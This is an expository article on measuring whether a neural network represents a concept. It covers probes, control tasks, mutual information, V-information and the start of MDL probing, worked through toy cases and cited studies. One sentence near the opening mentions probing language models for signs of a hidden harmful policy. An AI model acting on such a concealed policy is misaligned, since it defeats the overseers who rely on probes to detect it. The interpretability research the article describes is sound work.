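# Measuring Whether a Neural Network Represents a Concept by Description Length

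## What it means to say a network represents a concept

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of arithmetic steps. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input, and a representation is the activations at one chosen place in the network. Researchers say that the network represents a concept, or encodes it, when some procedure can recover the concept from those numbers. They have looked for parts of speech, sentiment, and signs that a language model is about to act on a hidden harmful policy.

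It is hard to define what it means for a network to represent a concept, because a powerful enough procedure can recover almost anything from almost any activations. One line of work counts the bits needed to write down a concept's labels given the activations, and either restricts the recovery procedure or adds the bits needed to describe it. V-information is the number of bits per label that the activations save when only a stated set of procedures is allowed. Minimum description length (MDL) probing adds the description length of the procedure to that of the labels. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the best achievable fit at each limit on complexity.

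### Labels, decoders and probes

To test whether a network represents a concept, a researcher first needs labelled examples. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the word "love", which is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". The label is the word's grammatical role, and the researcher wants to know whether it can be predicted from the network's activations for "love". A decoder is any rule that maps activations to a label. A probe is a decoder trained on labelled examples while the network is kept fixed. The most common kind, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and predicts the label from the sums. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, adds one or more layers of nonlinear units between the activations and the output, so it can express far more rules.

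*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review, traces probing to 2015 work on word embeddings. It treats the result of a probing experiment as a function of four things: the probe, the probe's training data, the network, and the network's training data. Papers often report the result as a fact about the network alone. Belinkov also found that authors took high probe accuracy as evidence of a representation's "quality", or of the "readability" or "extractability" of information in it, often without defining these terms. Several took low accuracy as evidence that the information was missing.

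*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes three claims about a model's representation of a feature. Weak decodability means that a linear probe finds a signal correlated with the feature on data like the probe's training data. Strong decodability means that the same probe, without retraining, still works after someone alters the inputs on which the feature depends. Steerability means that the model uses the signal in its decisions, which neither kind of decodability establishes.

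### Measuring information in bits

Accuracy counts right answers and ignores how confident they were. Codelength takes confidence into account. Suppose that a sender has the activations and the labels for a set of examples, and a receiver has only the activations. The codelength is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every label. If both of them hold the same decoder, and the decoder gives probability *p* to the true label, an efficient code spends −log₂ *p* bits on that label. A probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one quarter costs 2. At 99 percent the cost is about 0.01 bits, and a decoder that gave the truth one chance in a hundred pays 6.6 bits for the mistake. For labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the total is

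L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, point out that this sum is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifier training minimises, so training a probe amounts to training a compressor for the labels. The baseline code uses no decoder. With *K* equally probable labels, it needs log₂ *K* bits per label, which is about 5.5 bits for 45 part-of-speech tags.

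Entropy is the average codelength that the best possible code achieves when its designer knows the true probabilities:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Mutual information is the reduction in entropy that comes from seeing something else. For a label *T* and a representation *R*,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

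If one activation matches a balanced yes/no label 90% of the time and the other activations are irrelevant, the mutual information between the activations and the label is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits per label.

Mutual information depends on the true distribution, which is unknown, but any decoder gives a lower bound on it. An imperfect decoder's average codelength equals H(T | R) plus the gap between its probabilities and the true ones. This gap is never negative, so H(T) minus the codelength is at most I(T; R). Pimentel and colleagues estimated the entropy of English part-of-speech tags at 3.61 bits. With a probe on the activations of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, the average codelength was 0.23 bits per tag. The activations therefore carry at least about 3.38 bits of information per tag, up to sampling error.

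Entropy and mutual information describe random sources, whereas Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*, describes a single object. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the object and halts. A string of 10,000 ones has a very small *K* because a one-line loop can print it. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) illustrates the difference with a source that can send only two messages. The source's entropy is at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the messages are, but the *K* of each message can be arbitrarily large.

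Their later survey, *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2008), lists the properties that matter for probing. The digits of π appear random but have low complexity, since a short program generates them. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost always has a complexity about equal to its length, because fewer than one string in 2ᵏ has a description more than *k* bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language shifts *K* by at most a constant that does not depend on the object, although for a short object that constant can dominate. No program can compute *K* in general. Compression software gives upper bounds, but there is no general way to tell how close they are.

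### The capacity problem

Everything above leaves open which decoder to use, and both ends of the range cause trouble.

A weak decoder may miss a concept that is present in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to find, for each word in a sentence, the word it depends on grammatically. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, was right 89.0 percent of the time, and an MLP with one hidden layer was right 92.3 percent. Taken at face value, these results mean the activations contained some information about sentence structure that the simpler probe could not extract. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a linear probe can fail even when the concept is present, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count it as a misuse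 of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a concept is absent.

A stronger decoder is the obvious remedy, but it creates the opposite problem. An MLP with enough hidden units can approximate practically any function, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes that when the probe is an arbitrary universal approximator, a positive result may come from the probe's own expressive power. The decoder may compute the concept from other information in the activations, as a person with a dictionary and a grammar book could tag a sentence in an unfamiliar language. Or it may memorise the training labels, either for each example or for each word. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is "encoded in" a representation from one that is merely "computable from" it. They offer no test to decide which applies in a given case, but recommend using simple probes and baselines and considering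 description length.

Judging representations only by the simplest probes, or only by the most accurate one, gives absurd results. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) ranked representations by how well very simple probes did on them. The winner was nearly always a one-hot code, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which word it is, or even a random vector for each word. Both beat BERT because the answers to easy grammatical tasks depend mostly on the word's identity, which a one-hot code gives the probe directly. Pimentel and colleagues argue that choosing the most accurate probe instead just means building the best possible part-of-speech tagger, a research problem much older than probing.

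The same difficulty arises outside probing, when researchers try to match a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. They know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

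### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang responded to the problem by measuring how much a probe can memorise. They used a control task, which relabels the same data so that a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Love" might be tagged as a preposition throughout. To succeed, the probe has to identify the word from the network's activations and return its arbitrary tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

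The comparison used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and about 40,000 training sentences. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 percent on the real tags and 92.8 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Most of the MLP's extra capacity went into memorising, which the real task hardly required. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered real accuracy only to 97.2 percent and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Dropout, a popular way of restraining probes by switching off random units during training, had no consistent effect.

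Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently than accuracy did. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2 against 96.6 percent, but its selectivity was higher on the second, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there. The same probe on an untrained network reached 96.3 percent, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes that network from ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang propose thinking of probes as "craftspeople", whose results depend on their skill as well as on their materials.

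Pimentel and colleagues raised several objections in their 2020 paper. They argued that giving each word a single tag removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic task. The ideal solution to the control task is then a lookup table with no learned parameters that returns the tag seen in training and guesses the most common tag for a new word. Selectivity rewards probes that memorise poorly, although learning words is largely memorisation too. They also replied that if only a linear probe finds a difference between two layers of ELMo, the information is more accessible in one layer but not necessarily absent from the other.

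*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges a different assumption, that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. The paper probes a language model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That gap would have made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption about random labels, since a representation that makes words easy to identify also helps with random tags.

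Belinkov notes that control tasks that give each word a random tag suit properties of words, but that it is unclear how to extend them to whole sentences. Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to each case. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written-out reasoning to distinguish states that recover a task's answer when copied into another run from those that fail. States from early positions succeed more often than states from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The study therefore uses two controls, one that a probe can solve only by recovering the position and one that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity means something different for each control. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the second control, by an average of 0.284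 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Selectivity is therefore useful as a warning but is a poor definition of representation. Because it is the difference between two accuracies, it does not measure how much effort a probe needs to reach them. Its value also depends on a control task that the researcher designs. Voita and Titov later found that codelengths separate real tasks from control tasks much more clearly.

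### The equal-information argument

Pimentel and colleagues went further and questioned whether probing makes sense at all, at least if its aim is to find out how much information a representation holds. Their argument rests on the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. For any function *f*,

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S).

Processing a variable can lose information about a label and can never add any. A network's activations are a function of the input sentence *S*, so they carry no more information about the label than the sentence does. Now assume that no two sentences ever produce the same activations. In that case there is an inverse function that takes the activations back to the sentence, and the inequality applies to this function as well. For BERT the whole chain reads

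I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S).

The chain of inequalities begins and ends with the same quantity, so every term is equal. The activations therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar, or any other label, as the sentence does.

On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false dichotomy. If the goal is to estimate mutual information, the best probe, whatever its size, is the one with the shortest codelength, because it gives the tightest bound on that information. A perfect probe would then measure how far sentences determine their grammatical labels, which is a fact about language and not about the network.

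The uniqueness assumption is very safe for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. Pimentel and colleagues argued for it informally. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many real vectors, so an exact coincidence has negligible probability. They set aside the finite precision of computer arithmetic. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers. With probability one over the random starting weights, any two different prompts lead to different activations at the last position, and this remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. The theorem requires smooth components, and deliberate coarsening such as quantization,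 which rounds numbers to a few levels, can break uniqueness. The theorem does not cover BERT, which has a different design.

The proof also applies to an untrained network with random weights. Its activations identify the input just as uniquely as the trained network's do, so they have the same mutual information with every label. Since training does not change this mutual information, it cannot be what people mean when they say that a model has come to represent a concept.

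Mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues give an algorithm that rebuilds a prompt from its activations, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it runs the network on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose activations match, so this decoder contains a complete copy of the network. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states the general point in a way that fits probing well: recovery has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

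A second gap separates the theorem from any experiment. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, observe that the equal-information result describes an observer who has the true distribution, or unlimited data to learn it from. With finite data, processing the input can help. For example, BERT's activations contain no information that the sentence lacks, but they make a tagger much easier to train.

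In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. A function can strip the context from a BERT activation, so in theory BERT can never carry less information than fastText. But in their estimates for part-of-speech tags, BERT carried more information in only five of eleven languages, and it carried 0.13 bits less in Turkish. These results arose because the probes had too little data to approximate the right functions. Pimentel and colleagues urged the field to define "ease of extraction" rigorously but did not attempt a definition themselves. Their replacement for control tasks, which compares a representation with a stripped-down function of itself, did not supply one either. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, found this method and control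 tasks almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

### Four test cases

It is hard to check a proposed definition on real networks because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Four toy cases avoid this problem. Each case has 4,096 examples, and each example has 64 activation bits that are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each example also has a label that is equally likely to be yes or no, so a sender who ignores the activations needs 4,096 bits to send the labels. The cases differ only in how the label depends on the activations.

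| Case | The label | Mutual information per label |
|---|---|---|
| Written-out | The value of one fixed coordinate | 1 bit |
| Parity | The exclusive-or of three fixed coordinates: yes when an odd number of them are 1 | 1 bit |
| Enciphered | The first bit of the message that results from decrypting all 64 bits with a fixed 128-bit key | 1 bit |
| Coin-flip | A fair coin toss, independent of the activations | 0 bits |

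The enciphered case assumes a sound cipher, meaning that without the key, nobody can predict the label better than chance in any feasible amount of time.

Mutual information is the same in the written-out, enciphered and parity cases and differs only for coin-flip, which illustrates the equal-information argument. Intuitively, though, the first three cases also differ from each other. In the written-out case, the activations contain the concept explicitly. In the enciphered case, the activations determine the label completely, but most people would say that the key and the decryption routine produce it. Parity falls somewhere between, since combining three bits is a computation, though a small one. A weak decoder such as a linear probe fails on parity because no single coordinate correlates with the label. With ample data and ordinary training, the probe ends up giving every example a probability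 near one half.

Coin-flip tests for memorising. The 64 bits almost certainly differ from one example to the next, so a lookup table with 4,096 entries can return every training label but must guess on new examples. A smaller decoder can memorise only in part. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) shows that when labels are balanced and have no pattern, a decoder with a capacity of *P* bits can beat chance on its *N* training labels by a margin at most proportional to the square root of *P*/*N*. By the same reasoning, a decoder with 41 bits of capacity can average at most about 56 percent accuracy on 4,096 training labels, and a perfect score requires 4,096 bits.

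Selectivity works well in the coin-flip case, where real and control labels are both random and the difference in accuracy is close to zero. It works badly in the enciphered case. A decoder with the key built in and nothing left to train gets every real label right and half of any random labelling, so its selectivity is 50 points. A decoder that returns the correct coordinate in the written-out case has the same selectivity. Control tasks detect memorising, but they don't detect when a decoder computes the concept itself.

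A better account of representation should give a verdict that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of decoder. Two researchers who examine the parity case, one with a linear probe and one with an MLP, should not reach opposite conclusions about the same activations, or the account should at least say exactly what those conclusions are relative to. It should also separate reading a concept from computing it, by placing the written-out and enciphered cases far apart and giving parity a definite place between them. Whether the network uses the concept is a further question that a decoder alone cannot answer.

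People must also be able to estimate the quantity this account uses from a few thousand labels with an ordinary amount of computing, which rules out exact Kolmogorov complexity. The enciphered case shows that plentiful labels are not always enough. Each label eliminates about half of the remaining keys, so somewhat more than 128 of the 4,096 labels are enough to identify the right key, but finding it by trial would still mean searching through 2¹²⁸ possibilities. Any practical estimate will therefore depend on how much computing the observer has available as well as on the number of labels.

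## V-information: what a restricted decoder can extract

An encrypted message contains full information about the sender's plans, because an opponent with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. By Shannon's measure, then, practical ciphers hide almost nothing, so cryptographers began to consider only opponents with limited resources. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to machine learning in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They kept the form of Shannon's definitions but restricted which decoders an observer may use.

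### The definition

A decoder *f* takes activations *r* and returns a probability for each possible label. Write f[r](t) for the probability it gives to label *t*. The decoder must also return probabilities when it receives no activations at all, an input written ∅. The predictive family V is the set of decoders the observer may use. Its two V-entropies are the lowest average codelengths these decoders can achieve, without the activations and with them:

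H_V(T) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](T)]

H_V(T | R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

Here "inf" means the lowest value that decoders in V reach or approach, and E is the average over the true distribution. V-information is the difference between the two:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

V-information is the number of bits per label that the activations save a sender and receiver who have already agreed on the best decoder in V.

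The family V must meet one condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. If a decoder in V outputs some set of probabilities for any input, V must also contain a decoder that outputs those same probabilities for every input, including ∅. Logistic regression, a linear probe that turns its weighted sum into a probability, meets this condition because all its weights can be zero. Most neural networks do too, as long as training can change all their weights.

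Without the condition, which lets an observer ignore the activations, V-information can be negative. Suppose V contains a single decoder, which reads one coordinate and predicts the label with 99 percent confidence, or gives even odds when it has no input. In the coin-flip case, it is wrong half the time and needs an average of 3.3 bits per label with the activations. It needs only 1 bit without them, so the V-information is −2.3 bits.

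### Two limits

If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information, because V then includes the decoder that outputs the true probabilities. The equal-information argument therefore applies to an observer with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the distribution.

At the other extreme is a familiar statistic for numerical labels, such as a city's latitude. Let each decoder predict a bell curve with a fixed variance of one half, centred on a linear function φ(r) of the activations. Its negative log-probability, in natural units, is then the squared error (t − φ(r))² plus a constant. The constants cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

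I_V(R → T) = Var(T) − (mean squared error of the best linear fit) = Var(T) × R²,

where R² is the usual symbol for the share of variance that a regression explains and has nothing to do with the representation *R*. A researcher who reports the R² of a linear probe has thus already reported a V-information, up to the factor Var(T). Because of that factor, the value depends on units. Recording distances in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000, while mutual information stays the same. Categorical labels avoid this problem.

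### How it differs from mutual information

V-information keeps some of the properties of mutual information. It is never negative, and it is zero when the activations and the label are independent. Enlarging V can lower the two V-entropies but cannot raise them. V-information is the difference between them, so it could in principle rise or fall. It cannot fall if the smaller family already includes a predictor that outputs the true label frequencies, as logistic regression does for a yes/no label. In that case, V-information also never exceeds the mutual information.

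Unlike mutual information, V-information is not symmetric. Cryptography relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. If V contains every decoder that runs in a reasonable time, the input of such a function has a great deal of V-information about the output, but the output has very little about the input.

The data processing inequality fails as well. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a text encrypted under RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public. The text and its encrypted form determine each other, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the text's topic. Now let V be a class of ordinary language-processing models, *X* the encrypted text and *t* the decryption algorithm. Then

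I_V(t(X) → T) > I_V(X → T) ≈ 0.

Decryption has created information that V can use. Xu and colleagues count this as an advantage, since people train representations to make later predictions easier. A network layer can also create usable information. If a layer computed the exclusive-or of the three coordinates in the parity case and stored it as a new activation, the V-information for logistic regression would rise from 0 to 1 bit.

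The data processing inequality still holds for any processing that the decoders in V can do themselves. A linear transformation never increases V-information for linear decoders, because they can absorb the transformation into their weights. If a layer's activations depend only on the previous layer's, any rise in linear V-information from one layer to the next must come from a nonlinear step.

Xu and colleagues also tested the idea on videos of digits that move in a fully predictable way. Every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot be used to order them. With an image-generating network as V, the V-information from one frame to another depended on how far apart they were. The method recovered the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

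### Estimating it from data

In practice a researcher has *N* labelled examples and not the true distribution. The empirical V-information, written Î_V, uses the same formulas with averages over the examples. Suppose that every decoder's log-probabilities lie between −*c* and *c*. Xu and colleagues proved that for any δ below one half, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4 Rad_N(V) + 2c √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

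Rad_N(V) is the Rademacher complexity of the family's log-probabilities, which measures how well the family can fit noise. Each example gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and we find the decoder whose log-probabilities best match the signs. Rad_N(V) is the average of this best match over many draws of the signs. This resembles a control task, but it tests a whole family rather than one trained probe. For most common families, Rad_N(V) shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

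The theorem guarantees that if V is chosen in advance and is not too flexible, the best fit on a large enough sample gives nearly the right answer. Xu and colleagues' version for linear Gaussian decoders depends on the size of the inputs, labels and weights but not on the number of activations. Estimators of mutual information have no comparable guarantee for long lists of numbers. One popular estimator cannot give a value above the logarithm of its batch size, and another's variance grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

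The guarantee is loose for small samples. With 4,096 examples, probabilities kept between 1 and 99 percent, and δ = 0.05, the second term alone is about 0.5 bits. Typical errors are much smaller. In the coin-flip case, the true value is 0, but logistic regression fits 64 weights to noise, and each adds about 0.7 bits on average to the total for the sample. The total is roughly 46 bits, or 0.011 bits per label. The error is far larger for the family of all decoders, which contains a lookup table with every label in the sample, so the estimate is 1 bit per label.

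Researchers usually train the decoder on some examples and measure its codelength on others, which stops a lookup table from scoring well but can produce estimates below zero. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) uses V-information to test datasets for unwanted shortcuts. It sets a tolerance of 0.01 bits because an estimate can fall slightly above or below zero when the true value is zero. For logistic regression on the coin-flip case, the noise alone is about 0.01 bits.

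The theorem also assumes that someone has found the best decoder in V for the sample. Training reliably finds it for logistic regression. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that nothing guarantees this for families as large as language models, and that researchers assume the trained model is the best one.

### What a layer adds to a baseline

Some of what a probe finds in a deep layer was already easy to read from the input. The usual correction is to probe a baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, and subtract its score from the layer's score. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can fail, using a hypothetical representation that encodes parts of speech only where the word alone doesn't determine them. Most words are unambiguous, so the representation scores below the baseline and appears to contribute nothing,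 although it contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

Their alternative is conditional V-information. For a baseline *B*,

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

To estimate conditional V-information, a researcher trains one probe on the baseline concatenated with the activations, and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The parity case shows how the result can differ from subtracting the baseline's V-information from the representation's. Let V be a family of MLPs that can compute the exclusive-or, let the baseline be two of the three coordinates, and let the representation be the third. The baseline and the representation each have zero V-information about the label on their own, so subtraction gives 0. But the third coordinate determines the label once the other two are known, so the conditional V-information is 1 bit.

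Hewitt and colleagues used the method to re-examine ELMo, whose second layer had seemed to contain less grammatical information than its first. They used linear probes, with ELMo's word vectors as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditioning on it gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the gap came from word-level information that was harder to extract from the second layer. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve layers above its word vectors, part-of-speech information seemed to decline in the later layers, but the part that the word vectors lacked remained available in much deeper layers. For sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend.

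Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, applied conditional probing to Qwen3-32B, a language model acting as a customer-service agent. The agent calls software tools to look things up, and one call often needs a result from an earlier one. The probes predicted whether two calls were linked, meaning that the earlier one supplied an input to the later one. Of 1,129 pairs from 105 conversations, 286 were linked. A logistic regression using only the positions of the calls had a 0.792 chance of ranking a random linked pair above a random unlinked one. Adding activations from seven layers raised this to 0.869, a gain of 0.078 (95 percent confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127). Activations from an untrained copy of the network lowered the chance by 0.053.

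True conditional V-information can't be negative. The drop for the untrained copy reflects the difficulty of fitting a probe with 10,240 inputs to about a thousand pairs, and the use of a score that depends only on how the probe ranks the pairs, not on codelength. The gain from the activations shrank to 0.041 when the baseline also included the names of the tools. Enlarging V did not help, since an MLP on the activations scored 0.866, about the same as the linear probe.

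Conditional V-information can change without a change in the representation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On data with noisier studies, the activations' gain in R² over the baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the most a linear decoder could have gained from the full input fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The activations provided about 95 percent of the available gain in both cases, so the noisier data accounted for the drop.

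### Single examples

V-information is an average, and Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, break it down into contributions from single examples. Let *g* be the best decoder in V without the activations and *g′* the best one with them. The pointwise V-information of an example is

PVI(r → t) = −log₂ g[∅](t) + log₂ g′[r](t),

the number of bits that the activations save on that one label. Its average over the whole distribution is the V-information. The average over a subset is not the subset's own V-information, because both decoders were fitted to all the data.

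The PVI of a single example can be negative, unlike the average. In the written-out case, a decoder that is 99 percent confident saves 0.99 bits on each correct label but loses 5.6 bits on a label that was recorded wrongly. Ethayarajh and colleagues used low PVI values to find mistakes in text datasets. In a collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not, "Cynthia chewed." was marked ungrammatical and had a PVI of −3.5 bits. Some of the lowest-scoring examples were mislabelled, though others were merely hard.

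Measuring in bits also reveals overfitting earlier than accuracy does. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes through a dataset, V-information on new examples was at its lowest by the end, while accuracy had dropped only slightly from its peak. The models assigned less probability to correct answers well before they began to predict wrong ones. Training a probe for too long can likewise make a concept look less available than it is.

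### The four test cases

If V is logistic regression, the V-information in the written-out case is 1 bit per label, because the classifier can put all its weight on the coordinate that holds the label and bring the probability it assigns to the correct label arbitrarily close to 1. In the coin-flip case, the V-information is 0 because the label is independent of the activations.

Parity also gives exactly 0. Logistic regression's average codelength is a convex function of its weights, so every local minimum is a global minimum. When all the weights are zero, the slope with respect to each weight is proportional to the correlation between its input coordinate and the label. These correlations are all zero for parity, so zero weights are optimal and the decoder can do no better than even odds. The enciphered case gives 0 because logistic regression is quick to train, so if it predicted the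 label better than chance, it would be a practical attack on the cipher, which the case rules out.

Enlarging V changes some of these verdicts:

| Family V | Written-out | Parity | Enciphered | Coin-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression and MLPs with three hidden units | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus one decryptor with the key built in | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
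| All decoders | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Parity becomes extractable once V includes a small nonlinear network, and something similar happens with concepts in real networks. Othello-GPT is a language model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which moves flip the opponent's discs. Garg gave linear probes a baseline that recorded who had placed each disc but ignored flips. Adding activations raised accuracy from 80.8 to 98.9 percent when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. Adding activations from the layer before did not help when the labels were "black", "white" and "empty". Converting "mine" to "black" requires an exclusive-or with whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute. A nonlinear probe closed 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy on the black and white labels.

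Suppose V gains a single decoder that contains the decryption routine and the 128-bit key. This decoder gets every label right, so by the measure of V-information the enciphered label is now as available as the written-out one. V-information is defined using the best decoder in V and counts only the bits needed to encode the labels, not the bits needed to specify that decoder, however long its description is. The estimation bound doesn't reflect that length either, since one extra decoder barely changes the family's ability to fit noise.

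A sufficiently deep and wide MLP can carry out every step of the decryption with the key built into its weights, so a decoder family can include the key without anyone adding it on purpose. If V is the set of all MLPs of that size, the enciphered case has 1 bit of V-information by definition. But training would not find those weights in any feasible time, so a researcher who used this family would report roughly 0. For large families, measured V-information can therefore be very different from its defined value.

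### Is V just decoder capacity?

Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the dispute as still open. V-information does not settle it, because V is a free parameter that plays the same role as the size of the probe. In the enciphered case, the choice of V determines whether the decoder can extract all of the information or none of it.

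Hewitt and colleagues accept that V is a choice and argue that researchers should make it explicit. In their view, choosing V amounts to a hypothesis about how a network encodes something. For instance, an earlier probe tested whether distances in a sentence's grammatical tree appear as squared distances between activations after a linear transformation, and later work proposed other geometries. Hewitt and colleagues say that the reasons for choosing a particular V must come from outside the theory, and they decline to name a correct one.

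*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) suggests that researchers often choose a V without saying so. Almudévar and Ortega measured the similarity of two layers by how much of each layer's variance a decoder could reconstruct from the other, taking the lower of the two values. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image-recognition networks under three nested families of decoders: rotations, rotations with uniform rescaling, and all linear maps with a constant term. In every pair, a larger family gave a higher similarity.

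They then compared the scores from the middle family with standard similarity measures that use no explicit decoder. On simple fully connected networks, the scores accounted for 93.7 percent of the variation in the most widely used measure, centred kernel alignment, and for 91.2 and 65.0 percent in two others. This is good evidence that the first two measures behave as if they had a particular V built in, at least for these networks. The study did not include transformers. Almudévar and Ortega call the need to choose V a "crucial design freedom".

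V-information makes the choice of decoder family explicit. A researcher who reports 0 bits about parity for linear decoders no longer contradicts one who reports 1 bit for MLPs, because each result applies only to the family tested. Naming the family also makes clear which findings carry over to other decoders. If a family can output the label frequencies and can extract a concept, every family that contains it can extract the concept too. A failure to extract the concept carries over only to families contained in the one tested.

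Xu and colleagues showed why the choice of decoder matters in an experiment on fairness. They tested a method that hides an attribute, such as gender, from a dataset's features by training against a neural network that tries to predict the attribute. On three datasets, the method worked against the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could usually extract more information about the attribute.

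When there is a real observer, such as a codebreaker with known computing power or a classifier that someone plans to train on the features, the situation determines V and the objection is weak. But a claim that a network represents a concept usually doesn't specify an observer, and nothing in the definition of V-information makes linear decoders more suitable than a family of decoders with a decryption key.

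It also matters how the key got into V. Someone who had the key before seeing any labels can read the enciphered concept, so 1 bit is the right answer for them. But if they found the key by trying many decoders until one fitted the labels, they used the labels to choose V, and V-information has no term for that. MDL probing adds one by counting the bits needed to describe the decoder. Hewitt and colleagues point out that MDL probing still requires choosing a family of decoders, and they see its penalty for complex decoders as playing much the same role as the choice of V.

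## MDL probing: counting the cost of the decoder

V-information assumes that the sender and receiver already share the best decoder in the family, so a decryptor with the key built in adds nothing to the message length. Minimum description length (MDL) probing counts the information needed to convey the decoder as well as the labels. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the principle to Jorma Rissanen, who proposed in 1978 that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured description lengths for image classifiers, and Voita and Titov adapted their methods to probes.

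### The two-part code

The receiver has only the activations and cannot train a probe without labels, so the sender trains one, transmits its parameters θ, and then transmits the labels with the probe's help:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

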